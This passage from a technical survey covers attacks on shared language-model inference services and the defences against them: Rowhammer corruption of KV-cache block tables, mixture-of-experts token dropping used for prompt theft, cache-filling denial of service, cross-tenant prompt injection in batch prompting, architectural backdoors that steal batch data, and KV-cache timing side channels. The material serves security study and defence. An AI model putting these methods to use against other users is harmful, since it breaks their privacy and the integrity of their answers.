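Wang and colleagues measured the harm to integrity using 248 medical scenarios built from real patients' messages to an online consultation service. In each, the attacker described a harmless version of the victim's complaint, such as mild chest pain from food and stress when the victim had crushing chest pain and a numb arm. The researchers then changed the victim's block-table entry in software, so that the model answered the victim using the symptoms the attacker had described.

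Between 5.2 and 41.1 percent of the altered answers recommended less urgent care than the original answer and still seemed to fit the victim's question. Wang and colleagues tested seven models and used five other language models as judges, and differences between the judges account for much of the range. For Llama-3.2-1B, the rate was 5.2 percent with one judge and 31.9 percent with another. They checked how well the judges recognised answers written for a different patient, but they report no similar check on the urgency ratings, and no clinicians rated the answers.

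The subject of the attacker's question mainly affected whether the victim might notice something wrong. When the attacker described a complaint unrelated to the victim's, the model recommended less urgent care about as often as with a related complaint, but the share of answers that seemed to fit the victim's question fell by 11 to 19 percentage points. A service devoted to one subject therefore suits the attacker better than a general chatbot, because its users are more likely to ask similar questions.

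### What the physical demonstration used

Wang and colleagues carried out BlockJack physically on a desktop computer with an Intel Core i5-6400 processor and one 16-gibibyte DDR4 memory module. The computer ran the official CPU release of vLLM 0.25.0 with Llama-3.2-1B, and the engine had 512 blocks of 16 tokens each. They tried each kind of attack ten times, with a limit of 90 minutes per attempt. Three of the attempts on confidentiality succeeded, as did eight of those on integrity.

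These attempts had help that the attacker in the threat model would not have. The researchers used a kernel module, which an ordinary tenant could not install, to place the block table in memory they knew to be vulnerable. In a separate test of a placement method that did not use the module, the table landed in the right place in 36 of 302 tries. The researchers also paused the engine while causing the flips, because it competed with their program for access to memory. They ran each attempt on a freshly started engine, when block numbers are easiest to predict.

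The demonstration also ran on a CPU, whereas most services run their models on GPUs. Since version 0.25, vLLM has by default kept the block table in GPU memory when it runs dense models (those without experts) on a GPU. Attacking the table there would need GPU Rowhammer, which Wang and colleagues did not attempt. They reproduced both effects on two other engines, SGLang and Sonar, by changing the tables in software.

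### Defences and their cost

No single software check covers both kinds of corruption.

| Defence | Flipped value in a cached block | Changed block number | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECC | Repairs one flip per protected unit; more may cause a crash or go unnoticed | Same | Some memory and speed |
| Checksum on each block | Detects it before reuse | Misses it | Reading whole blocks again |
| Assignment validation | Misses it | Detects it before use | A comparison while the model runs |
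| Separate engine for each tenant | Does not prevent it if tenants still share memory chips | Keeps the request within its own tenant's cache | No shared caching or batching |

Yamamoto and Matsuura added a checksum to vLLM in about 100 lines of code. The engine verifies a shared block each time before a request reuses it, and discards the block if the checksum has changed. This caught all 120 simulated flips and raised no false alarms. A flip that occurs just after a check can still affect one batch, but the next check catches it.

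Yamamoto and Matsuura measured no slowdown from the checksum, but their test was easy because it handled one request at a time on a computer whose processor and GPU share the same memory. On an ordinary GPU server, their version would have to copy each block to the main processor before computing its checksum. A 2,000-token instruction fills 125 blocks, or about 281 mebibytes. Copying them over a link that carries 25 gigabytes a second takes about 12 milliseconds, and 85 such requests a second would use the whole link. Yamamoto and Matsuura acknowledge that their measurement is a lower bound on the slowdown. They suggest computing the checksum on the GPU, mainly to shorten the time between checking a block and using it.

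Assignment validation protects the block table instead. The engine keeps a separate record of which blocks it assigned to each request, compares the table with this record before using an entry, and rejects any mismatch. There is little data to check, since the same 2,000-token instruction needs only 125 entries of four bytes each. However, the engine consults the table at every step of an answer, so the check runs far more often than a checksum on reuse. Wang and colleagues say that the check slows the engine, but they give no figures.

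The vLLM maintainers responded differently to the two reports. Yamamoto and Matsuura reported the missing checksums on 8 April 2026 and supplied a patch. The maintainers declined it because they considered the threat implausible in current deployments. In November, Yamamoto and Matsuura raised their own severity score for the flaw from 1.8 to 5.3 out of 10, largely because flipping a chosen bit could also make the service unusable.

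Wang and colleagues reported BlockJack to vLLM and SGLang on 15 September 2026, and to Sonar nine days later. vLLM confirmed it as a vulnerability within a week, and Sonar's maintainer reproduced it independently in November. Wang and colleagues report no response from SGLang. vLLM and Sonar both wrote patches that validate block assignments, and these rejected every corrupted entry in Wang and colleagues' tests. The patches don't check the stored keys and values, so a bit flip in a shared block would still go unnoticed unless the hardware detected it.

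## What can an attacker do by sharing only a batch or a queue?

Tenants who share no cache entries and cannot disturb each other's memory still compete for places in a batch and in a queue. An attacker who takes those places may change or delay the victim's answer without altering any stored data.

### Crowding out another user's tokens

The router in a mixture-of-experts model sends each token to the experts that score highest for it, but some versions limit how many tokens an expert accepts per step. Hayes and colleagues, who first described an attack on this limit, give it as

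capacity = round(*k* · *C* · *B* · *T* / *n*)

where *B* is the number of requests in the batch, *T* the number of tokens in each, *n* the number of experts, *k* the number of experts per token, and *C* a slack factor that allows for uneven demand.

Suppose two users each send two tokens to a model with two experts, and *k* and *C* are both 1. Each expert can then accept 1 × 1 × 2 × 2 / 2 = 2 tokens. If all four tokens score highest at expert 1 and the engine assigns places in batch order, the first user's tokens fill both places at that expert and the second user's tokens get none.

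| Token, in batch order | Places left at expert 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First user, token 1 | 2 | Expert 1 processes it |
| First user, token 2 | 1 | Expert 1 processes it |
| Second user, token 1 | 0 | The layer drops it |
| Second user, token 2 | 0 | The layer drops it |

A dropped token skips the expert and passes to the next layer unchanged. The second user still gets an answer, but the model left out part of the computation for it.

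Hayes and colleagues tested the attack on Mixtral-8x7B, an open model with eight experts per layer. The attack fails on Mixtral's default setup, which has no capacity limit, so they added a limit of 38 tokens per expert for a batch of 96. The attacker wrote seven of the eight requests and put the victim's last. The victim asked for the sum of 1 and 1. Before the attack, the model gave "2" a probability of 25.9 percent and "1" about 20 percent. After the attacker's tokens filled one expert and displaced a single token of the victim's, "1" became the more likely answer. The two probabilities were already close, and a more confident answer would presumably be harder to change.

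The attack failed when the victim came first in the batch, when the order was random, and when each expert could accept at least half of the batch's tokens. Coming first does not fully protect the victim if each token goes to two experts, because the engine assigns all first choices before any second choices. The same attacking requests caused an error in one of two similar sums, which is slight evidence that an attacker could disrupt a type of question without knowing its exact wording. For sensitive requests, Hayes and colleagues suggest running the model twice with the batch in different orders and investigating any difference between the answers.

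### From a displaced token to a stolen prompt

In *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, Yona and colleagues used the same competition to read the victim's text. Their model uses expert-choice routing, in which each expert takes the highest-scoring tokens from the whole batch until it is full. When an attacker's token and a victim's token compete for the last place, the one with the higher score gets it, whatever the order of the batch. But if the two tokens and everything before them are identical, their scores are equal and the order decides. The attacker can therefore submit a guess at the victim's next token and confirm it if the result changes when the two requests swap places in the batch.

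The attack recovered 4,833 of 4,838 tokens, and 996 of 1,000 messages in full. Each message was a common English word spelled out letter by letter, so the attacker had only 27 candidates for each token (the lowercase letters and a space) instead of Mixtral's 32,000. The attack needed up to 100 queries per token. Because the number of queries grows in proportion to the number of candidates, searching the full vocabulary could take more than 100,000 queries per token, if nothing else changed.

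The attacker also needs a copy of the model to work out which experts processed a token. With *N* experts in each of *D* layers, there are 2^(*DN*) possible routes. That is 65,536 for the two layers the researchers tested, and 2²⁵⁶ for all 32 layers of Mixtral. Yona and colleagues say the attack is currently infeasible against real systems, although they expect improvements. For instance, attacking the last layer instead of the first might remove the need to trace routes.

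Several other assumptions limit what the two experiments say about a real service.

| Assumption | Needed by | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Experts have a limited number of places | Both attacks | No token displaces another |
| The attacker writes the rest of the batch (7 of 8 requests, or 31 of 32) | Both attacks | Other people's tokens take places the attacker needs to control |
| The attacker sets the order of the batch | Both attacks | Hayes and colleagues can no longer put the victim last, and Yona and colleagues can no longer compare two orders |
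| The victim's message is in every batch the attacker sends | Prompt theft | The attacker cannot test one guess after another |
| Equal tokens tie exactly, and order breaks the tie | Prompt theft | A correct guess looks like a wrong one |

The researchers had to modify Mixtral to meet the last assumption. Mixtral does not use expert-choice routing, so they replaced its router, and they rounded some of its numbers to make ties occur. The tie-breaking rule comes from how one version of PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, behaves on a GPU. On a CPU, the same function breaks ties inconsistently.

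Routing can also give away a prompt when the attacker and victim are in different batches. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026) argues the claim in its title but doesn't explain how an outsider would obtain a record of the selections. *MoEcho* (2025) describes one way. A program on the same hardware measures traces of the model's activity, estimates which experts were busy and in what order, and uses this to infer the user's secrets. The attacker must therefore be able to run code on that hardware, as in a Rowhammer attack.

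### Routing in current models

Most open mixture-of-experts models now run without a capacity limit, partly for the sake of quality. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) reports that models perform better when no tokens are dropped, although the difference nearly disappeared in models with 1,024 experts. Some models also do part of their routing without using context. According to NVIDIA's *DeepSeek V4* documentation, the first few layers of that model look up each token's experts in a fixed table. Another tenant cannot change that choice, but the token could still be dropped if an operator added a capacity limit.

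Removing the limit exposes the service to a different attack. Large models usually spread their experts over several GPUs, and all the GPUs must finish a layer before any of them can go on. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RepetitionCurse*, send text so uniform that the router gives nearly all of it to the same few experts, and everyone in the batch waits for the GPUs that hold them. The attacker needs only ordinary access. If each token goes to *k* experts, and each of *M* GPUs holds *E* experts per layer, the busiest GPU receives at most

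min(*k*, *E*) / (*k* / *M*)

times its fair share. For Mixtral on eight GPUs, with one expert each, that is 1 / (2/8) = 4.

The delays were smaller than this bound because routing affects only part of the work. In tests on eight GPUs, the time to first token rose by 7 to 65 percent, depending on the model, when half of each batch was hostile. It rose by 20 to 148 percent when whole batches were hostile, which delays the users waiting behind them. Huang and colleagues judged nearly all of 139 popular model configurations vulnerable. On commercial services, they found that hostile prompts took at least 1.5 to 4.7 times as long to produce a first token as normal prompts of the same length, but that test measured only the attacker's own wait. The largest ratio was for Kimi-Linear, which reached only 1.6 in their laboratory on 32 GPUs, so something besides routing may have slowed those prompts.

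An operator can prevent this delay by dropping the excess tokens, as *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) proposes to speed up inference. Dropping 12 percent of overloaded tokens made one version of Mixtral 85 percent faster. But dropping tokens brings back the limit that Hayes and colleagues exploited, so an attacker who overloads an expert can compromise the integrity of other users' answers instead of the service's availability.

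Expert-choice routing may also return. *Expert-Choice Routing Enables Adaptive Computation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) proposes it for models that produce many tokens at once and refine them in steps. Prompt theft would be possible in these models only if the experts choose among several users' tokens together. A designer can prevent it by having the experts choose among the tokens of one request at a time.

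### Models that mix requests

An attacker who can alter the model before the service installs it can slow the service without competing for places. *Trigger the Straggler* (2026) describes a tampered router that sends 94.5 percent of its assignments to chosen experts when a secret trigger appears. The attack raised the 99th-percentile time to first token by 43 percent and reduced throughput by 14 percent.

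*Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor made by adding a few operations to a model. When a request contains the trigger, these operations copy data from one batch position to another, so the attacker can receive another user's answer or replace it with their own. A variant that steers the model's internal state made three small models repeat the victim's question in 93 to 100 percent of tests, when the researchers chose the best layer for each model. The attacker does not control who shares the batch, so the victims are whichever users are in it at the time. The attack falls outside the ordinary co-tenant threat model because the attacker supplies the model as well as using the service.

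The defence also applies to models that nobody has tampered with. Küchler and colleagues wrote a checker that gives each user's input a numbered label and follows the labels through every operation in the model. For each value, it keeps only the smallest and largest labels of the inputs that could have influenced it. If these differ, more than one user could have influenced the value. If every output carries only its owner's label, the checker has proved noninterference within the batch for the input sizes it examined, excluding timing.

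The checker proved 361 of 1,680 public model files safe, found leaks between requests in 269, and was inconclusive on the rest. All the leaks came from one operation, which compresses numbers to eight bits by dividing the range between the smallest and largest values in the whole batch into 255 steps. If one user's values run from −4 to 4, each step is about 0.03. If another user's request in the same batch contains a value of 36, the range grows to 40 and each step to about 0.16, so the first user's numbers are rounded five times more coarsely. Küchler and colleagues think this leak may be difficult to exploit, and they did not build an attack on it. Still, one ordinary request can change another's answer this way in an unmodified model.

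### Making answers independent of the batch

Even a model without such an operation can give slightly different results in different batches, because computers round after each addition, so the order of additions affects the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. According to *Detent* (2026), the batch affects this order because the engine chooses among many kernels (small GPU programs) and their settings based on how much work the batch contains. Each choice groups the additions differently.

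A kernel *K* is batch-invariant if, for every request *x* and any two batches *B* and *B*′ that contain it,

*K*(*B*)ₓ = *K*(*B*′)ₓ, bit for bit

where the subscript picks out the result for *x*. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) defines the property this way and requires it to hold whatever the size of the batch, the other requests in it, and the position of *x*. If a whole model meets this condition, no one can change another user's answer by choosing what to put in the batch, and the attacks of Hayes and Yona and their colleagues become impossible. Invariant kernels alone are not enough, however. If the router still drops tokens when an expert is full, the answer depends on the batch even if every addition happens in a fixed order.

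Thinking Machines Lab introduced batch-invariant kernels for language models, and vLLM and SGLang both support them. In a test by *LLM-42* (2026), one request that required a reproducible answer forced its whole batch through these slower kernels and cut throughput by 56 percent. A service that let customers request reproducible answers individually would therefore give each of them a way to slow down the others. *LLM-42* suggests that such slowdowns may be why operators have used the kernels mainly for debugging and verification.

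Newer designs aim to reduce the slowdown. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to a repeatable shape so that the engine can keep most of its fast kernels. *Detent* (November 2026) holds constant the information that kernel selection depends on, and reports nearly normal speed. The *DeepSeek V4* report also describes batch-invariant kernels, but uses them to make training and inference match exactly. Security has seldom been the motive for this work, and most of the differences it removes are harmless rounding differences. None of these designs prevents one tenant from delaying another.

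### Holding up the queue

*Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) first examines attacks that trick a model into writing extremely long answers. These attacks hardly affected other users as long as memory was plentiful, because continuous batching lets short requests start and finish while a long one runs. Even when 50 to 75 percent of requests were hostile, other users' time to first token rose by only 3 to 5.7 percent.

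That protection fails when the memory for the KV cache runs out. Because vLLM normally admits requests in order of arrival, a request at the front that needs more memory blocks than are free holds up every request behind it, including those that would fit. If the running requests outgrow the memory, the engine evicts the newest one, discards its keys and values, and recomputes them later. The Fill and Squeeze attack uses long answers to fill the memory, then smaller requests to keep it so full that the engine repeatedly evicts and recomputes other users' requests.

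The attacker needs to know how full the memory is, and can estimate this from the pace of their own answers. At each step, the GPU reads the cached keys and values of all running requests, so the time per token is roughly

*t* ≈ *a* · *F* / *W* + *b*

where *F* is the number of cached tokens in use, *a* the bytes per token, *W* the speed of the GPU's memory, and *b* the time for everything else. At 128 kibibytes per token and one terabyte per second, 100,000 cached tokens add about 13 milliseconds to each step, and 200,000 add about 26. Everyone on the GPU experiences the same slowdown, so the attacker's own tokens reveal the total load. They do not reveal what anyone has written.

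With 16 concurrent requests, a linear fit explained 98 percent of the variation in pace. An estimator that sorted memory use into ten levels was right 87 percent of the time in the laboratory. The researchers also observed a commercial deployment of a much larger model, without attacking anyone. An estimator trained on that deployment was right 77 percent of the time, or 68 percent when a gateway split traffic between two copies of the model. The attacker has no access to the victim's system and must know or guess what it runs to train the estimator on a matching model and GPU.

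The main tests used vLLM on a single GPU. The table gives the average time to first token for other users.

| Model | No attack | Fill and Squeeze, with plain-text requests | Most effective earlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 s | 11.05 s | 1.80 s |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.13 s | 97.83 s | 10.55 s |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.08 s | 5.31 s | 13.29 s |

The attacker's tokens would have cost less than a dollar per run. Wang, Fan and colleagues call earlier attacks largely ineffective, but their own results only partly support this. On two of the three models, an earlier attack delayed other users by more than ten seconds, and on the DeepSeek model it did more harm than the plain-text version of their attack. Timing still matters. In a separate test on Qwen3-8B, sending only the heaviest requests, regardless of the state of the memory, caused a delay of 3.6 seconds, compared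 with 12.1 seconds for the full attack. SGLang was vulnerable to cruder flooding, partly because it reserves memory in advance for tokens a request might still generate.

The attack depends on scarce memory. At the same strength, it no longer worked when the model ran across eight GPUs. Heavy traffic from honest users cut the attacker's costs by about 40 percent because it had already filled much of the memory. The attack was also much weaker on Llama-3.1-8B, which tends to end its answers early. On that model, other users' time to first token did not rise, although the average time for each later token went from 32 to 54 milliseconds.

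Operators can weaken the attack in several ways. Letting small requests pass a blocked one removes most of the waiting, although an attacker could send small requests too, and customers with long documents might wait longer. Limiting each customer's share of the cache stops one customer from filling it, as long as the limit applies to the person or company paying rather than to each account, since an attacker can open several accounts. Sending answers in bursts hides the pace of individual tokens, so the attacker has to guess when to act. Filters for strange-looking prompts do not help, because the plain-text requests are ordinary writing.

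### Several users in one prompt

In batch prompting, an application puts several users' questions after a shared opening in a single prompt, and the model answers them in one numbered list. Unlike ordinary batching, which keeps each request's tokens from attending to the others', this puts a malicious question in the context of every other user's answer, making it a form of prompt injection between tenants.

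Yue and Yao (2025), in *Efficient but Vulnerable*, built a benchmark of 8,000 such prompts, each with five questions on mathematics or reading comprehension. In each prompt, they added one of 150 hostile instructions to one question. Some instructions were to attach something to every answer, such as a link to a phishing site, and others were to change the answers. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, first without a defence, then with an instruction to treat each question independently, and finally when the attacker also told the model to ignore that instruction.

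| Model | No defence | Defensive instruction | Attacker tries to override it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5 | 46.2 | 80.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.8 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 75.8 | 55.4 | 67.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (100 prompts) | 96.8 | 85.7 | 91.5 |

Instructions that changed the answers cut GPT-4o's accuracy on mathematics from 92.0 to 24.6 percent. Doubling the number of questions per prompt made little difference. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, which Yue and Yao attribute to better instruction following, but Claude's results show that a capable model can also follow the defensive instruction. All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. Yue and Yao had no deployed service to test, and their example of a company that joins strangers' questions this way is hypothetical.

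They had more success with a detector that examines the model's internal state after it has processed the prompt. On two small models, the detector distinguished attacked prompts from clean ones with 94 to 98 percent accuracy when its training included the same hostile instructions, and 92 to 94 percent when it did not. If 7 percent of clean prompts set off a false alarm and one prompt in a thousand is hostile, there would be about 70 false alarms for each real attack. The service can tolerate this because it can respond to an alarm by answering the five questions separately, losing only the saving from joining them.

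A service could also answer every question separately from the start. Batch prompting saves money mainly by processing the prompt's shared opening once for several questions. An exact prefix cache does the same without putting one customer's question into another's context.

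## Can an attacker who cannot read other users' text still infer it?

An exact prefix cache still leaves one clue, the faster first token after a hit. An attacker can test a guess by sending the guessed text, called a probe, and checking whether the delay fits a hit or a miss.

Song, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, estimate the difference from the hardware. A model performs about two operations per parameter for each token of a prompt. With 7 billion parameters and an A100 GPU, which performs at most 312 trillion operations a second, each token takes at least

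2 × 7 × 10⁹ / (312 × 10¹²) ≈ 0.045 milliseconds.

Loading a token's stored key and value takes less than a hundredth of the time needed to compute them. The saving on one token is hard to detect, but 1,000 cached tokens save about 45 milliseconds. *Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) measured a similar model on the same type of GPU. With a shared opening of 2,119 tokens, the first output token took 33 milliseconds when the opening was cached and 150 milliseconds when it was not.

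### Confirming a text and reconstructing one

An attacker who already has a candidate text can confirm it with a single request if the signal is clear. Suppose an application sends prompts of the form "Show transactions for account 12345678 in May". Anyone who knows the template can fill in an account number and learn whether someone has asked about that account, but not who asked.

Reconstructing an unknown text is much harder. In a cache with 16-token blocks, one wrong token makes the whole block miss, so the attacker can't tell whether the other 15 were right. Addagada calculates that a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens allows 152,000¹⁶, or about 10⁸³, different blocks. If the cache matches single tokens, as SGLang's does, the attacker can find them one at a time, and 16 tokens take at most 16 × 152,000 guesses, or about 2.4 million. A language model that predicts likely next tokens cuts this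 to a few guesses for most tokens. A known template also helps. If only an eight-digit account number is missing, there are 10⁸ possible values whatever the block size.

Reconstruction therefore requires partial matches or a known template, and usually a good predictor that splits text into the same tokens as the target model. The victim's entry also has to stay in the cache through many probes, while the attacker's requests compete for the same memory. Addagada points out that success rates can't be compared across papers when one attacker reconstructs a text and another only confirms it.

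### From Early Bird to the attacks of 2026

In Early Bird, Song and colleagues tried to recover a chatbot's secret system prompt by measuring the time to first token. They ran SGLang on their own machines, with the attacker on the same local network. A single measurement detected 88 percent of cache hits but mistook 10 percent of misses for hits. With ten measurements per guess, these figures improved to 99 percent and 0.3 percent.

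Each guess took 20 requests because the attacker repeated the measurements and also timed a comparison prompt that was sure to miss. Recovering a token took 5.57 guesses on average, or about 111 requests. The reported accuracy of 89 percent is for individual tokens, and most prompts were recovered only in fragments. Among the half of the 200 prompts where the attack worked best, it recovered about 12 tokens on average and 81 at most.

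*I Know What You Asked*, presented by Wu, Zhang and colleagues at the NDSS security conference in February 2025, describes PromptPeek, an attack that needs no precise timing. SGLang's scheduler ordered waiting requests by how much of their prompt was already in the cache, most first, so it served a correct guess before incorrect ones. The attacker could therefore identify the correct guess from the order in which their own responses returned.

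PromptPeek recovered all or part of the prompt in 95 percent of cases when the attacker knew nothing about the prompt, and in 99 percent when the attacker knew the template and wanted only the user's input. More than 90 percent of tokens took fewer than ten guesses, but a few took thousands. The token "Frank", from a question about the Frankish Kingdom, took 4,093 guesses without background knowledge and 24 with it. In one case, 60 guesses revealed a user's sex, age, weight and height. These counts leave out the filler requests that make the change of order visible, so the attacker actually sends many more requests.

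The attack depended on that scheduling rule, and Wu, Zhang and colleagues did not study engines that serve requests in order of arrival, as vLLM normally does. Sun and Xiao have since attacked such engines in *Where the Savings Go* (2026), which also compares their method with earlier ones. InputSnatch fills in the fields of a known template. OptiLeak (2026) uses reinforcement learning to make better guesses, and SpliceLeak (2026) targets caches that reuse text outside the prefix.

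| Attack | What the attacker observes | Reported cost | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Bird | The probe's time to first token | About 111 requests per recovered token | Reconstruct a system prompt |
| PromptPeek | The order of the attacker's own responses | 18 to 212 guesses per token on average, plus filler requests | Reconstruct a prompt, token by token |
| InputSnatch | The probe's prefill time | 300 to 600 preparatory runs, then probes for each field | Reconstruct a prompt, field by field |
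| OptiLeak | Order of responses, or the probe's time to first token | 20 guesses and 40 filler requests at a time | Reconstruct a prompt, token by token |
| SpliceLeak | A pattern in the probe's time to first token | As few as 63 requests per token | Find a text's length, then its content |
| Sun and Xiao | When the attacker's other requests finish | 20 to 176 requests per text | Confirm a text |

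### A busy server blurs the probe's timing

Abu Bakar (2026), in *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, timed probes on a vLLM server that other people were using, and added controlled amounts of artificial traffic. The study measures the gap between cache hits and misses with Cohen's *d*, the difference between their average times divided by the typical spread. *d* averaged 0.78 without added traffic and fell to 0.21 with two background clients. Adding more clients made no statistically significant difference.

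A later experiment varied how much of the time background requests overlapped with the probes. Abu Bakar calculated the chance that a random hit is faster than a random miss, which is 0.5 if timing reveals nothing. That chance fell from 0.65 without added traffic to 0.53 at about 60 percent overlap, then rose to 0.57 when the overlap was nearly complete. Repeating the probe helped little at 60 percent overlap. If each try is independent, a majority vote over nine tries would be right only 56 percent of the time there, compared with 90 percent without added traffic.

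A cache hit saves the same work on a busy server, but waiting times vary so much that the saving is hard to detect. The signal was weakest when traffic came in bursts. It also weakened under load on a vLLM setup spread over two machines, while two tests on SGLang were inconclusive. Abu Bakar does not present contention as a defence, and an attacker can wait for a quiet period.

*CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) also found that cache hits and misses became nearly indistinguishable as the request rate rose. Both studies timed only the probe's own response.

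### Where the saved time goes

In Sun and Xiao's analysis, a cache hit shortens the wait for every request queued behind it, because the engine uses the time saved to start those requests sooner.

Suppose each engine step has room for 2,000 tokens and takes 150 milliseconds when full. A 2,500-token probe is at the front of the queue, followed by three requests of 1,000 tokens each. All four are for one-token answers. If another user's request has left 2,000 of the probe's tokens in the cache, the engine can skip processing them.

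| Request | Work up to its end, after a miss | Finishes in | Work up to its end, after a hit | Finishes in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 2,500 tokens | Step 2 | 500 tokens | Step 1 |
| A | 3,500 | Step 2 | 1,500 | Step 1 |
| B | 4,500 | Step 3 | 2,500 | Step 2 |
| C | 5,500 | Step 3 | 3,500 | Step 2 |

The engine skips 150 milliseconds of work once, but all four requests finish 150 milliseconds earlier. More generally, suppose the engine must process *n* tokens to reach the end of a request, with a budget of *B* tokens per step. The request finishes in step ⌈*n*/*B*⌉ after a cache miss and step ⌈(*n* − *h*)/*B*⌉ after a hit, where *h* is the number of cached tokens. Because the engine releases results only at the end of a step, even a small saving can make a request finish a whole step earlier.

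Sun and Xiao confirmed this on vLLM with an 8-billion-parameter model. After a hit of 1,024 tokens, each of the 16 requests behind the probe finished 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier. An attacker can therefore detect the hit from their own requests behind the probe. Sun and Xiao call these requests listeners, and they do not contain the candidate text. The attacker counts the steps in which the listeners finish, which is much less sensitive to queueing delays than the probe's response time is.

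The saving can also show up in other ways. Other cached data may stay in memory longer, and a GPU that has been idle runs its next steps slightly faster.

### Comparing two worlds

Sun and Xiao define a safe cache by comparing two worlds. In the hit world, the victim sends the secret text, so a later probe finds it in the cache. In the miss world, the victim sends an equally long text that nobody else uses, and the probe misses. Everything else is the same. A defence hides the hit completely only if it achieves noninterference, meaning that the attacker cannot tell the two worlds apart from anything they observe, including the timing of every later token, error messages and bills.

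The definition also allows for imperfect defences. A mechanism is (*β*, *ε*)-secure if, for every workload *W*, every victim *a* and every set *O* of other accounts within the rate budget *β*,

TV(view_O(*W*), view_O(*Wᵃ*)) ≤ *ε*

Here *Wᵃ* is the same workload with every text that *a* shares with other accounts replaced by fresh random text. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the two worlds' probabilities for any event. The rate budget limits how many requests and input tokens the attacker's accounts can send in any period, and how many requests they can have in progress. *ε* is the allowed leakage.

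For a single secret text, this distance equals the one-shot advantage of the best possible attacker. With one probe, that advantage is the probability that the attacker answers "cached" when the probe hits the cache, minus the probability of the same answer when it misses. Guessing scores 0 and a perfect attacker scores 1.

The definition is strict because it covers every workload, including an idle server, and attackers whose accounts the provider cannot link. It also requires victims' answers to have fixed lengths, and victims' later requests may depend on when answers arrive but not on what the answers contain. Without these conditions, a victim's own behaviour could reveal the secret even if every account had a separate cache.

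Besides confirmation, the definition covers guessing a secret from several candidates. Sun and Xiao prove that if the candidates are equally long and differ in a single aligned segment, and the one-shot advantage is at most *ε*, an attacker whose best prior guess is right with probability *p* can raise this to at most *p* + (1 − *p*) × 2*ε*. With four equally likely candidates and *ε* = 0.01, the limit is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.02, or 26.5 percent. The proof assumes that the service reads content only for cache lookups, so it does not apply to services with semantic caches or content filters.

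### One probe at half load

In their main test, Sun and Xiao replayed recorded Azure conversation traffic on one vLLM server. With the server at up to half its capacity (2.3 to 2.9 other requests a second), a single probe detected texts of 256 tokens or more with an advantage of at least 0.98. The result held when they repeated the test with every setting frozen. Before they corrected a flaw in how the test read the listeners, an earlier run had scored only 0.50 to 0.94 on 256-token texts.

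With the server at a quarter or half of capacity, the probe's own response time gave the attacker an advantage between −0.03 and 0.19 for a 1,024-token text. This agrees with Abu Bakar's finding that load hides the probe's signal, but the listeners still revealed the hit.

There was one false alarm in 782 trials where the text was not in the cache, and the true rate is probably below 0.61 percent. Even a rate this low matters to an attacker who tests many unlikely texts. If only one candidate in 1,000 is in the cache, the results guarantee only that at least 14 percent of positive answers would be right.

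In one test, a victim asked questions that a document-search application answered from 48 Wikipedia articles, and an attacker tried to tell which of four passages the application had retrieved first. The attacker was right 97 percent of the time on an idle server and 85 percent at half load, against 25 percent by chance. This attacker knew when the victim asked each question, which a stranger usually would not.

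Other settings weakened the attack:

- **Several servers:** with four servers and a router that sends each request to the server holding its prefix, the advantage was 0.60 to 0.71 for 1,024-token texts and at least 0.90 for 4,096-token texts. When the router took turns among the four servers, one probe for a 1,024-token text scored at most 0.11, but honest users also lost most of the reuse.
- **Larger steps:** on a GPU where vLLM's default budget is 8,192 tokens per step instead of 2,048, the advantage for 1,024-token texts was at most 0.45.
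- **Heavier load:** at three quarters of capacity, the advantage ranged from 0.66 to 0.98, mainly because the engine had sometimes evicted the victim's text before the probe arrived.

Sun and Xiao measured no deployed service, so they do not know the step budgets, routing or retention times of commercial ones. Their attack works best when no other request arrives during a short window around the probe. On their main GPU, they estimate that the window would stay clear 80 percent of the time only if fewer than about ten other requests arrived each second. Under load, they show only that an attacker can confirm a text, not reconstruct one.

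### Defences designed around the probe

Sun and Xiao quote what the papers on twelve defences allow the attacker to observe. The table covers four of these defences and adds what remained visible once the attacker could also watch later requests.

| Defence | What the attacker observes, in the quoted passage | What remained visible |
|---|---|---|
| SafeKV | Time to first token | Any text the system judges safe to share (by argument) |
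| CachePrune | A yes-or-no signal that a probe reused cached entries | Retrieved documents (by argument) |
| KVGov, noise option | Time to first token of the attacker's own requests | Hits of 1,024 tokens or more, with an advantage of about 0.99 |
| CacheSolidarity | Which parts of a request hit or missed | The first hit by another user, 0.98; the defence's own flags, 0.97 to 0.98 |

Two of these threat models are broader than the quoted passages suggest. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which introduces SafeKV, also allows the attacker to coordinate many accounts and time every token. Addagada's wording covers all the attacker's own requests, which would include listeners. Both papers therefore already give the attacker the capabilities the new attack needs, but neither examines how a cache hit affects the requests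 behind it.

Several researchers have suggested delaying the response to a cache hit so that it takes as long as a miss. Sun and Xiao tested an ideal version of this defense, in which the probe's own response doesn't reveal the hit. The listeners still detected it with an advantage of 0.96 to 0.99 on vLLM and SGLang, because the GPU had still skipped the work a miss requires.

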